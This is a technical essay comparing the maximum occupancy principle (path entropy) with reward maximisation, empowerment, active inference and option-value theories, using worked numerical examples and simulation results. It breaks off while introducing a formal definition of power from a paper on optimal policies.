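The theorem by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues explains why their measure is a logarithm, but not how much weight the agent should give to variety in its own actions compared with variety in the world. The theorem treats an action and its result as a single event, which amounts to setting α equal to β. They introduce separate weights afterwards and set β to 0 in most of their simulations. The theorem therefore doesn't fully support their claim that path entropy is "the only reasonable" way to make their idea precise.

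### The best policy

The optimal values satisfy a version of the Bellman equation in which a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions:

V*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp{ [ β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ] / α }

The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its term in the sum. An action becomes exponentially more likely as the future it leads to becomes more valuable, but no available action has a probability of 0. Multiplying α and β by the same number doesn't change the policy, so only the ratio β/α matters.

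One can find the values by setting them all to 0, putting them into the right-hand side of the equation to get better estimates, and repeating with the new estimates. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the same solution from any starting values, and that no policy does better than the one this solution gives.

In the three-door example with α = 1 and β = 0, the room has two actions that lead to cells of equal value, so its value V satisfies V = ln(2e^(0.9V)) = ln 2 + 0.9V, which gives V = 10 ln 2, or about 6.93. (The successive estimates are 0.69, 1.32 and 1.88, and the fiftieth is 6.90.) Nothing varies behind the other two doors, so both have a value of 0. In the hallway, the door to the room has a weight of e^(0.9 × 10 ln 2) = 2⁹ = 512, and the other doors each have a weight of e⁰ = 1.

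| Door | Worth | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 1 | 1/514, or 0.2% |
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 1/514, or 0.2% |
| Room | 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.93 | 512 | 512/514, or 99.6% |

Once in the room, the agent stays or switches with equal probability at every step. The theory therefore explains both why the agent chooses the room and why it uses it. The agent that maximised two-step empowerment got stuck in the hallway when it was given the option of waiting there. A MOP agent with the same option waits about half the time, so it leaves after two steps on average, almost always for the room.

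The theory gives the locked cell and death the same value, because an agent with only one thing to do has no path entropy whether it is alive or not. A MOP agent choosing between the cell and the exit would pick each with equal probability. The preference for the room depends on foresight. At γ = 0.5, the room is worth 2 ln 2 and has a weight of only 2, so the agent enters it half the time and takes the exit a quarter of the time.

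### Entropy compared with a default policy

Reinforcement learning researchers often measure variety relative to a default policy, such as choosing evenly among the available actions. With this default and n available actions, the agent earns H(A|s) − ln n at each step instead of H(A|s). Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that this change removes the preference for having more actions. The agent can now earn at most 0, and it can earn that in any state by choosing evenly. In the room it earns ln 2 − ln 2 = 0, the same as in the cell or after death, so it picks each of the three doors a third of the time. In their simulated world with food, an agent using this measure moved at random and soon starved.

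The preference returns if the default policy has the same list of actions everywhere, even in death. This subtracts the same constant from every state, so the optimal policy matches MOP's. But the default policy would then include actions that the agent can't take, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find hard to justify.

### Food, a cat and a pole

The first simulation had four connected rooms, each 5 by 5 squares with food in one corner. At each step the agent could move to a neighbouring square, including diagonally, or stay put. Each step used 1 unit of energy. The agent could store up to 100 units, and it died if it ran out. Its discount factor was 0.99, and it received no reward for eating.

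Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the MOP agent with a random walker and with an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, plus a bonus 100,000 times smaller for reaching food. To vary the rewarded agent's behaviour, they made it choose actions at random 45% of the time, and it still survived as long as the MOP agent.

Over 50,000 steps, the MOP agent entered all four rooms. It visited every square unless each meal provided very little energy. The rewarded agent spent most of its time near one food source and on average didn't cover the whole grid. The random walker died early. With only 5 units of energy left, the MOP agent headed for food with little or no variation.

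The MOP agent ate often when it was given a small energy store and rarely when it was given a large one. Changing the balance between food reward and entropy had a similar effect on an agent that valued both. How often an animal eats is therefore poor evidence about whether food is its goal.

In the second simulation, the agent was a mouse that shared an arena with a cat. The mouse had a home that the cat couldn't enter, but the only food was outside, and an obstacle divided the arena. The cat moved at random, but in the open it was about 55 times as likely to step directly towards the mouse as directly away. The MOP mouse often lured the cat around the obstacle and then ran to the food. It fled from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when it was close to starving.

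The MOP mouse circled the obstacle in each direction about equally often. A mouse with a reward of 1 for each step alive went clockwise in as many as 90% of its circuits, even though the researchers had added enough random actions to its behaviour to match the two mice's lifespans. A reward maximiser always takes the better route, however small the difference. If one of two routes is worth 0.1 more to a MOP agent after discounting, the agent takes that route only 52.5% of the time.

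The third simulation used the pole on a cart. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues let the pole lean up to 36° either way before the agent "died". The agent could make a large or small push in either direction, or no push. The MOP agent moved widely along the track and kept swinging the pole from side to side, which they compare to dancing. An agent rewarded for each step it stayed alive kept the pole close to upright.

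These comparisons are weaker evidence against reward maximisation than they appear. In a world without chance, every way of surviving for ever earns the same reward for staying alive, so this reward permits the varied behaviour that MOP requires. An agent that never erred and broke ties at random could, for example, wander through the four rooms until it had just enough energy to get back to the food. The rewarded agent didn't wander like this, because the bonus for food broke the ties and because an agent that often acts at random is safer near food. In the main pole comparison, the rewarded agent took no random actions, so in principle it had no reason to prefer upright to any other position from which it could still save the pole. Its preference presumably came from the calculation, which estimated values between grid points and so made positions near the limit look slightly dangerous.

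### Larger systems

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues could not compute exact solutions for a simulated four-legged robot, so they trained neural networks using soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, with the reward set to 0. The robot "died" if its body came too close to the ground or rose too high. It learned to stand and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun around. Robots rewarded for staying alive spent long periods almost still, even when random actions were added.

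Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then gave the robot an energy store and put food a short distance away. The MOP robot went straight to the food, then made random excursions from it. It reached the food much faster than the robots rewarded for survival. The researchers had trained five of the rewarded robots, but left one out of this analysis because it often failed to find the food.

The MOP robot got no reward for standing, but its designers treated falling as death. If a fallen robot could have kept waving its legs, it would have had much less reason to stay up. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that a reward specifies what an agent should accomplish, whereas terminal states define what a MOP agent should avoid. The designer of a MOP agent therefore still has to choose the terminal states, although this leaves much more of the behaviour open than choosing a reward does.

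In 2024 Chiara Mastrogiuseppe and Rubén Moreno-Bote extended the principle to neural activity as NeuroMOP. They simulated a network of neurons with fixed random connections and trained a controller whose actions were currents injected into the network. Certain patterns of activity, such as those that used too much energy, counted as terminal. The controller kept the network's activity highly variable when this was safe and became nearly deterministic when it wasn't. This suggests one way variable neural activity could coexist with reliable performance, but the evidence comes from an artificial network, not brain recordings.

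### Comparisons with empowerment and active inference

Researchers who developed MOP also ran the main comparisons with rival theories. In 2023, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* reported that agents following the other two theories kept to a small set of states and actions, both in a grid and on the cart with a pole. Only the MOP agents consistently moved in varied ways.

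The 2024 paper describes similar tests in more detail. In the four rooms, an agent that maximised five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, an empowerment agent kept the pole near upright, as in the earlier experiments. Each agent moved to whichever state had the highest empowerment, so its behaviour could vary only because of ties between states or errors in the calculation.

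The active inference agent minimised its expected free energy, which doesn't include the entropy of its actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that its optimal policy is therefore deterministic unless two or more actions are equally good. They also show that in a world without chance, a long-horizon agent that prefers all living states equally behaves like one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive.

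The result in the four rooms depended heavily on the choice of preferences. The agent was set to prefer the squares with food slightly over the rest, and even a tiny difference made it settle at the food. With exactly equal preferences, all the safe actions tied, and the agent could vary its behaviour. The agents also always knew their state, so active inference's preference for informative observations had no effect.

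Mylonas and Moreno-Bote built a world in which that preference can affect what the agent does. It is a grid of 5 by 5 squares with food sources in two opposite corners, and the agent can see whether a source has food only by going there. At each step, a full source has an 80% chance of staying full, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. An agent that leaves a full source is therefore 80% sure after one step that the source still has food and 68% sure after two, and its confidence keeps falling towards 50%. In this version of MOP, the agent's state includes these beliefs, and the equation for the optimal policy otherwise stays the same.

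The MOP agent could store up to 30 units of energy. It roamed widely when it had more than about 15 and headed for food when it had less. The active inference agent usually settled at one food source, which gave it both energy and clear observations. A parameter d sets how consistently this agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy. At d = 0.5 it explored widely but lived for only 539 steps on average. At d = 10 it lived for 4,883 steps and spent 99.8% of its time at a single source.

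The two agents had similar lifespans, and similarly varied choices, when d was 0.8:

| | MOP | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The active inference agent made fewer trips than the MOP agent at every value of d that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried. It could act quite randomly from step to step and still stay near the food.

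The result depends partly on the active inference agent's penalty for dying. Its preferences gave death a probability of one in a million, which implies a penalty of −ln(0.000001)/(1 − 0.99), or about 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote instead used 100, as if the agent's preferred probability of being dead were 0.37, because the agent then both survived and explored. With a penalty of 1,382, the agent lived much longer but moved around less. With no penalty and a low d, it ranked being nearly dead above being well fed. The penalty of 100 therefore makes the active inference agent behave more like a MOP agent than its own preferences imply.

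The test of empowerment was less informative. Its horizon was five steps, but the two sources are eight steps apart, so an agent at one source couldn't take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote rejected a horizon of ten because it would need too much computation.

The MOP agents unsurprisingly ranged most widely, since MOP maximises the variety of paths. An active inference agent with a high d survives longer. Kiefer treats both theories as ways of maximising entropy while staying alive. In his view, the main difference is that the need to survive is explicit in active inference, whereas in MOP it follows from terminal states having no value.

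### Does a MOP agent seek out noise?

With β above 0, the agent also values uncertainty that it doesn't control. Suppose the hallway has a fourth door, which leads to a locked cell with a screen that shows a new coin toss at every step. The agent's only action there is to stay. With β = 1, watching the coin is worth 10 ln 2, as much as having a choice at every step in the room. With β = 0.5, it is worth half as much. But if the screen shows rolls of a six-sided die instead, the cell is worth 5 ln 6, or 8.96, and the agent prefers it to the room. AI researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because an agent that seeks unpredictability may keep watching static indefinitely.

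Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square or left it in place. Agents with a higher β spent more time in the noisy room, but agents with a higher γ spent less, because they gave more weight to how hard it was to reach food from there. Results were similar for the cart when each push in half of the track failed with a certain probability. Agents with β = 0 avoided that half, while those with β = 1 were drawn to it, most strongly when the probability of failure was intermediate. Depending on β and the probability of failure, this could shorten an agent's life considerably.

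Foresight keeps an agent away from noise only when the noise threatens its future, which the die on the screen does not. Setting β to 0 removes the attraction, but it also makes the agent indifferent to unpredictability that animals may well care about. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues think β describes an agent's attitude to risk, and they cite evidence that people prefer noisy televisions under some conditions. If β differs between animals, a researcher has to measure it in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another. Otherwise the theory could fit both an animal that likes noise and one that avoids it.

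A negative β would make the agent prefer predictable results. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that this approximates empowerment, but they don't explore this case. With β = −1, the cell with the coin is worth −10 ln 2, so the agent would prefer death to watching a harmless coin.

A positive β also produces what Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a basic form of altruism. An agent shares a 5-by-5 grid with a pet that moves at random. When closed, a fence along the middle column confines the pet but not the agent, which can open or close the fence with a lever in one corner. With β = 0, the fence is open about half the time, because using the lever is just one more action. With β = 1, the agent leaves it open almost all the time. A pet beside the closed fence typically has six possible moves, with an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79. Opening the fence gives the pet nine moves and an entropy of ln 9,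 or 2.20, and this entropy counts towards the agent's total.

The agent gives up some use of the lever and the pet gains freedom, but "altruism" is too strong a word for this, because the agent would do the same for a ball that rolled around at random. If the pet always walked the same route, opening the fence would add nothing to the agent's path entropy, however much the pet wanted to get out.

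### How many actions does an agent have?

Suppose the room in the three-door example gets a second button that switches cells exactly as the first one does. The agent now has three actions there instead of two, so the room's value rises from 6.93 to 10 ln 3, or 10.99, even though the agent can't reach anywhere new.

The same change can reverse a preference. If the locked cell has three buttons that do nothing, it too is worth 10 ln 3. In the hallway, the cell's weight is 3⁹, or 19,683, compared with 512 for the original room, so the agent chooses the cell about 97% of the time, even though its empowerment there is 0 bits. Duplicating every action also affects how the agent treats danger. With two copies of each action, the original room's weight would rise from 512 to 262,144, so the agent would take the exit far less often.

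Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues welcome the idea that some places offer more actions than others. They connect it with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an animal's surroundings allow it to do. In their grid, a square beside a wall offers fewer moves than one in the open, and the agent's behaviour changed when they gave every square the same nine actions. They leave open how an agent finds out which actions are available. Affordances explain why opening a door is an action only where there is a door, but not whether two buttons with the same effect are one action or two.

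A defender of MOP could treat actions with the same result as a single action. The redundant buttons would then add nothing, but someone would have to decide which results are the same. If the state records which button the agent pressed, the results differ and the buttons count separately again. This change would also bring MOP closer to empowerment, which counts distinguishable outcomes. A defender could instead accept that redundant actions have value. A prisoner who can sing, pace or do press-ups has a fuller life than one who can't move, even if none of these changes anything outside her body. The value of extra actions is plausible for singing and pacing, but much less so for three identical buttons.

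The problem is worse when actions are continuous, as they are for the four-legged robot. If a motor can exert any force between −1 and 1, choosing evenly across the range gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. In a unit four times as large, the same forces lie between −0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is −0.69. Each step the agent stays alive would then lower its total, so it would do better to die, which scores 0. The designer can avoid this by choosing a smaller unit or by giving death a low enough value, but a low value for death is a penalty for dying, much like the one in a reward function.

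## Is keeping options open just reward maximisation under another name?

A MOP agent maximises an expected, discounted sum of numbers. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained their four-legged robot with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that other researchers use to maximise reward, and set the reward to 0. A critic can therefore argue that MOP is a theory of reward maximisation with an unusual reward.

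Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues concede part of this. Soft actor-critic is a form of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its expected reward plus a bonus of α times the entropy of its actions. They acknowledge that MOP with β = 0 is the special case in which every reward is 0, but reply that this description obscures their main result, that an agent can look for food without any reward for food. The critic can accept this result and still claim that the bonus is itself a reward. With every reward at 0 and no bonus, all policies would be equally good, so everything the robot learned to do came from the bonus.

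A better reply is that the bonus depends on the agent's policy. Suppose an agent in the room with two cells stays put 90% of the time. With α = 1, it earns −ln 0.9, or 0.11, for staying and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, for switching. If these were fixed rewards, it should switch every time. But once it always switches, switching is certain and earns 0. Under the best policy, the agent takes each action half the time and earns ln 2 for either. If we then fixed the reward at ln 2 for both actions, the agent would earn the same whatever it did and would have no reason to keep mixing them.

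### Straight lines and curves

The occupancy measure makes this difference exact. It records how often an agent uses each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

These shares add up to 1. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in the first cell of the room and switches at every step has a share of 0.53 for switching out of the first cell and 0.47 for switching out of the second. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, start from the standard result that the expected return is a weighted sum of the shares:

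G = [1/(1 − γ)] Σ r(s,a) d(s,a)

A policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure d. If one policy's occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, its return lies halfway between theirs, so it can't exceed both.

We can write path entropy in the same terms. If d(s) is the total share of state s, the agent's probability of taking action a there is d(s,a)/d(s), and

V = [1/(1 − γ)] Σ d(s,a) [ −α ln( d(s,a)/d(s) ) + β H(S′|s,a) ]

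The α term is nonlinear in d, because d also appears inside the logarithm. The β term is linear, since the uncertainty of an action's result doesn't depend on how often the agent takes it, so in a known world a designer could write this term into an ordinary table of rewards. A fixed reward could therefore reproduce a MOP agent's attraction to noise, but not its preference for varying its own actions.

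The other theories divide along the same line:

| What the agent maximises | Depends on its policy? | Depends on the transition probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying alive | No | No |
| Empowerment of the states it visits | No | Yes |
| Minus expected free energy, if it can see its state | No | Yes |
| Path entropy, β part | No | Yes |
| Path entropy, α part | Yes | No |

Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does, so a designer could calculate the empowerment of each room in a building and use the results as rewards. But she would have to recalculate them if someone moved a lock.

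### The conflict with expected utility

If a corridor forks into two locked cells, an agent that always picks the same side has a path entropy of 0. An agent that picks a side at random has a path entropy of ln 2.

| Chance of going left | Return if left pays 1 and right pays 0 | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

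An agent that maximises expected utility and values each path at 0 must also value every lottery between them at 0. This follows from the independence axiom, because replacing part of a lottery with something equally good can't improve it. Going left for certain is the same as having two half chances of going left. If we replace one of those half chances with going right, the result should be equally good, but a MOP agent strictly prefers it.

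Adding memory to the state doesn't help here, although it allowed many goals that seemed to have no reward to be expressed as one. Whatever the state contains, a known MDP with a fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, and the actions of a deterministic policy have no entropy. An agent rewarded for balancing its past choices could learn to alternate between left and right, but anyone who knew its last choice could predict its next one.

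A defender of expected utility can say that going left after an even choice is a different outcome from going left when that was certain. If the two outcomes have different utilities, the agent no longer violates independence. But its utility then depends on what it might have done as well as on what happened. The histories in Bowling and colleagues' theorem contain only observations and actions, so the theorem doesn't cover such a utility. By the same argument, people whose choices in Allais's problem seem to violate independence wouldn't be violating it either.

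Violating independence often leads people to make plans they later want to abandon. A MOP agent avoids this problem because the entropies of successive steps add up, so its best policy from any state is the same however it got there.

However, a robot has a path entropy of ln 2 only if it chooses at random itself when it reaches the fork. Suppose an engineer tosses a coin to decide whether to build a robot that always goes left or one that always goes right. Before the toss, the two paths are as likely as they would be for a robot that chooses at random, but either robot she builds will have a path entropy of 0.

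### Recovering variety with a changing reward

Zahavy and colleagues study goals that consist of minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure, one that curves upwards like a bowl. Examples include copying an expert's occupancy measure, earning reward while keeping an average cost below a limit, and spreading visits as evenly as possible over states and actions. They prove that no fixed reward can express some of these goals, using entropy as their example. But they also show that an ordinary reward-learning algorithm can solve such problems if the reward changes. Their method is a game between a learner and a second algorithm that sets the reward:

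1. The reward-setter examines the average occupancy measure of all the policies so far, and gives a higher reward to the actions that would improve it most.
2. The learner finds a policy that does well under this reward.
3. The two steps repeat, and the average occupancy measure approaches the best possible one.

Suppose that seven of the first ten policies go left at the fork and three go right. The reward-setter can even them out by offering −ln 0.7, or 0.36, for left and −ln 0.3, or 1.20, for right. The next four policies therefore go right, which brings both totals to seven. With suitable algorithms, the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes at most about four times as many rounds.

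The entropy in their example isn't MOP's. An agent that walks around a fixed loop of ten squares spreads its visits perfectly evenly in the long run, but its path entropy is 0. The same approach could work for MOP, because maximising path entropy is also a convex problem. If we calculate how much a little more of each action would add to the α part, we get −α ln π(a|s), which is the amount that MOP pays for that action. (The guarantees assume that rewards have an upper limit, which this one lacks when a probability is close to 0.)

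The title *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* suggests more support for the critic than the result provides. Each policy in the series can be deterministic, like the engineer's robots, and the variety then appears only in their average. The learner does maximise reward in every round, but we can't explain why the reward changes between rounds without mentioning the goal of spreading out.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to non-convex goals. DIAYN, a method for learning diverse skills, trains an agent so that an observer can tell which skill it is using from the states it visits. Zahavy and colleagues show that DIAYN maximises the same quantity that GAIL, a method for imitating experts, minimises, and that only the minimisation is a convex problem. For non-convex goals, their algorithm provides only upper and lower bounds on the best possible result.

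### Variety when the reward is unknown

A reward maximiser may still have reason to act unpredictably when it has something to learn or faces an opponent. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine showed that maximum entropy reinforcement learning solves some problems of both kinds.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, describe an agent that knows only how likely each possible path is to be the one that achieves its goal. It keeps trying until it succeeds, and aims to do so in as few attempts as possible. For example, a doctor who doesn't know what illness a patient has might prescribe a new treatment at each visit until one works. If the agent uses the same policy at every attempt, it should choose each path with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is the right one. This policy also maximises the sum of entropy and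 a reward equal to half the logarithm of that chance.

Suppose a cookie has an 80% chance of being in the left jar and a 20% chance of being in the right one. An agent that always looks in the left jar will never find a cookie in the right one. An agent that looks in each jar half the time needs 2 attempts on average, and so does one that looks left 80% of the time. An agent that follows the square-root rule looks left two-thirds of the time and needs 0.8 ÷ ⅔ + 0.2 ÷ ⅓ = 1.8 attempts on average.

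With a reward of 0, as in MOP, the corresponding belief is that every path is equally likely to be the right one. (This is exact if nothing happens by chance, every path has the same number of steps and there is no discounting.) We could then describe a MOP agent as seeking a reward without knowing where it is. But an agent that remembered where it had looked would try the left jar and then the right, and need only 1.2 attempts on average. Acting randomly is best here only because the agent can't learn from its failures. Eysenbach and Levine also acknowledge that their general proof shows only that *some* uncertain goal fits each solution of this kind. This result is weak in the same way as the proof that some reward fits any behaviour.

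Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, deal with an opponent who chooses the reward after seeing the agent's policy. They prove that expected reward plus action entropy equals the return that the agent would get if the opponent chose the worst reward from a certain set. At the fork, with an original reward of 0, the opponent can choose any rewards for left and right that satisfy

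exp(−r_left) + exp(−r_right) ≤ 1

He could offer a reward of 0.69 for each direction, or 0.11 for one and 2.30 for the other. If the agent always goes left, he can make the reward for left as close to 0 as he likes by raising the reward for right. If it goes left 90% of the time, the lowest he can push its average reward is 0.33. If it goes each way half the time, he can't push the average below 0.69. In each case, the lowest average equals the entropy of the agent's choice.

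In the same paper, Eysenbach and Levine trained two policies for a robot to push an object to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained on reward alone always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes and often got past it. They caution that this protection requires a fairly large entropy bonus. To guarantee good results when the world changes, they also have to train the agent on a more pessimistic version of the reward.

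These results show why entropy is useful to an agent that cares about reward. But they depend on the agent's ignorance or on an opponent, so they don't reduce MOP to the pursuit of a known reward. In the four rooms, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' agents knew how the world worked and had no opponent, and they still varied their routes.

### When active inference amounts to staying alive

Active inference is closer to ordinary reward maximisation. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' version, the agent minimises the discounted total of ln[ p(s′|s,a)/q(s′) ], where p(s′|s,a) is the probability of the next state and q(s′) is how strongly the agent prefers that state, expressed as a probability. If each action has only one possible outcome, p is 1 and each term becomes −ln q(s′). The agent then maximises an ordinary discounted reward, with ln q(s′) as the reward at each step.

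Suppose the agent prefers ten living states equally and gives death a probability of one in a million. Each step alive then scores about −2.30, and each step dead scores about −13.82. Adding 13.82 to every score and then dividing by 11.52 turns the scores into 1 and 0 without changing the best policy. So an agent with equal preferences among living states behaves exactly like one that earns 1 for each step it stays alive.

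The proof assumes a discounted, endless future and requires death to keep counting against the agent forever. If scoring stopped when the agent died, dying would let it avoid an endless series of −2.30 scores.

If actions have uncertain results, the agent also receives a bonus for that uncertainty, but in a known world this bonus is still a fixed number for each state and action.

Kiefer objects that this version leaves out part of the theory. In a fuller version, the agent assigns probabilities to whole plans and minimises their average expected free energy minus the entropy of those probabilities. Suppose it is in the hallway and considers plans of four steps. Plans that use the exit score much worse and get almost no probability. Of the rest, one takes it to the locked cell and eight take it to the room, where it has two choices at each of the three later steps. If all nine have the same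 expected free energy, the agent gives them equal probability and so heads for the room eight times as often as the cell. It favours variety in its own actions, much as a MOP agent does, and a fixed reward can't reproduce that.

### Two attempts at a single theory

Kiefer regards empowerment, active inference and MOP as ways of maximising entropy under a constraint. Empowerment favours a wide range of actions, provided that the agent's actions can be inferred from their results. MOP has no explicit constraint, but Kiefer argues that it needs one because an agent that valued entropy for its own sake should find death attractive. A real body decays after death, and its parts can then end up in far more arrangements.

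The objection is a good one if β is above 0. Suppose the exit in the three-door example leads to a decaying body that takes on one of 100 equally likely arrangements at each step. With α = β = 1, dying has a value of 10 ln 100, or about 46, compared with 6.93 for the room. With β = 0, the decay adds no value, because a dead body takes no actions. But someone has to decide which changes in the world count as the agent's actions, and Kiefer regards this choice as a hidden requirement that the agent continue to exist.

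In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote and colleagues instead take path entropy as the basic quantity and treat the other theories as variants of it. A negative β approximates empowerment. If the agent's beliefs are treated as its state, a large β approximates a theory in which agents try to gain information as fast as possible. Dropping the entropy of actions and adding a penalty for leaving preferred states gives the free energy principle. Counting only the uncertainty of the state reached after a fixed time gives causal entropic forces.

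The approximation to empowerment fails where the two theories disagree most. An agent with a negative β would still usually choose the locked cell with three useless buttons over the room, even though its empowerment in the cell is 0. Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge the related point that mutual information, unlike entropy, doesn't add up over time. The room's empowerment is the same over ten steps as over one, but its undiscounted path entropy is ten times as large.

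They also list an extreme case in which each theory leads to odd behaviour. For the free energy principle it is the dark room, and for agents that seek information it is the noisy television. A MOP agent in a casino would stay forever at a roulette wheel with a vast number of possible bets. These predictions differ even though the formulas are related, so experiments could tell the theories apart. Their example for reward maximisation, Buridan's donkey, is less convincing. The donkey is equally hungry and thirsty and starves halfway between hay and water. But hay and water are both worth more than starving, so a reward maximiser would go to one of them even if the two are equally valuable.

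Moreno-Bote and colleagues also argue that an infinite penalty for dying couldn't replace MOP's terminal states, because it would produce a deterministic agent that stayed as far from danger as possible. This doesn't follow in a world without chance. Every way of avoiding death is then equally good, as it is with a reward for staying alive, so the penalty permits varied behaviour without requiring it.

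### Which agents are still reward maximisers?

If a reward maximiser is any agent that maximises an expected, discounted sum of numbers, the critic is right about MOP. But this definition puts very few limits on behaviour, because the numbers can depend on anything, including the agent's own action probabilities.

The reward hypothesis is more informative if the reward has to be a fixed function of state and action. In a known world, agents that seek survival or high empowerment then count as reward maximisers, as do active inference agents that can see their state and have no preference for varied plans. A MOP agent doesn't, because it prefers a random choice between two paths to either path alone. If the function also has to stay the same when the world's transition probabilities change, agents that seek empowerment no longer count, and in general neither do the active inference agents.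 Agents rewarded for staying alive or for keeping their bodies in balance still count.

The mechanistic claim is harder to separate from MOP. The four-legged robot's networks learned to estimate future path entropy and used the estimates to adjust its actions, as they would have with future reward. A neuroscientist who found signals in an animal's brain that behaved like value estimates would still have to find out what quantity they estimated.

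## Are options valued for the sake of goals, or goals for the sake of options?

A woman with savings may value them for what she plans to buy, or because she likes having choices. Most economists would favour the first kind of explanation even if she has no plans yet, because she will eventually want something that money will help her get. On this view, options matter for the sake of goals. Under the maximum occupancy principle (MOP), her goals are instead ways of keeping her options open.

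### Options as insurance

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied choices that can't be undone, such as building on a natural area. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide next year. Building now brings a benefit of 1 this year, and a dam brings 6 after that whether the government builds it now or next year. Leaving the valley alone brings nothing this year and either 10 or 0 after that, with equal probability. The government will learn which before it decides next year.

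If the government had to fix a plan today, it would build, because a dam is worth 7 in total and the valley only 5 on average. But if it waits, it can keep the valley if that turns out to be worth 10 and build the dam if not. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, and the option value is the 1 it adds over the best fixed plan. Waiting is better even if the government is indifferent to risk, since the calculation only compares averages. But the government must expect to learn something, because without new information waiting is worth at most 6. The choice must also be hard to reverse. If the government could remove a dam and restore the valley for free, it would build now and get 1 + 8 = 9.

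In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) applied similar reasoning to people who don't know their own future tastes. He considered someone who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. Ahn and Sarver (2013) give the example of a diner who is unsure whether she will want salad or steak. Suppose she has two equally likely moods. In one, salad is worth 3 and steak 1, and in the other the values are swapped. A menu with only one of the dishes is worth 2 on average, while a menu with both is worth 3. If she knew her mood, she would value a menu as highly as its best dish, so the menu with both would be worth no more than the better of the two single-dish menus.

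Kreps's theorem concerns people who can rank all menus consistently and whose rankings meet two conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any part of it.
- If adding soup to a menu doesn't improve it, adding soup to a longer menu that includes all the same dishes doesn't improve that one either.

The second condition makes sense because, if soup adds nothing, there is no mood in which the diner would prefer it to everything already on the menu. Kreps proved that rankings of this kind are exactly those that we can represent with a list of moods s and a utility u(x,s) for each dish x in each mood:

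V(menu) = Σₛ max over x in the menu of u(x,s)

The diner behaves as if she will find out her mood, choose the best dish for it, and value the menu by the total. (The utilities already include how likely each mood is.)

But the theorem doesn't show that she is thinking about her future moods. A mood with probability 1/2 in which steak is worth 3 adds as much to the total as one with probability 1/4 in which steak is worth 6. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard representations of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs, and tries to separate them by letting the choice of menu depend on outside circumstances. Ahn and Sarver instead compare the diner's choice of menu with what she later orders, and this comparison can also reveal moods she failed to foresee.

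The same preferences have other explanations. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that anyone who meets the first condition can be described as an extreme pessimist, who values a menu by its best dish in the worst possible mood. In the example, this pessimist values each single dish at 1 and the menu with both at 3. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* points out that people may also value freedom of choice in itself. So Kreps's theorem shows that goals can explain a preference for longer menus, but it doesn't rule out that people simply like having more to choose from.

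### How much is one more option worth?

Suppose someone has n options whose values she will learn before she chooses. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are below x is xⁿ, and it follows that the best one is worth n/(n + 1) on average. By comparison, a MOP agent that chooses evenly among n actions with equally good futures gains ln n:

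| Number of options | Average worth of the best | Entropy of an even choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 6.91 |

Going from 100 options to 1,000 raises the average worth of the best option by less than 0.01, but it raises the entropy by 2.30, as much as going from 1 option to 10. Part of this difference comes from assuming that no option can be worth more than 1. If very large values were possible but rare, the average worth of the best option could keep growing about as fast as ln n.

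If a reward maximiser knows what each of its options is worth, and the best is worth 0.9, another worth 0.6 adds nothing. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) values an extra action even if it knows everything about that action.

### Power as average success

A person may have settled goals that an observer doesn't know. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what agents are likely to do when we know their environment but not their reward. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

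Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [ V\*(s) − r(s) ]

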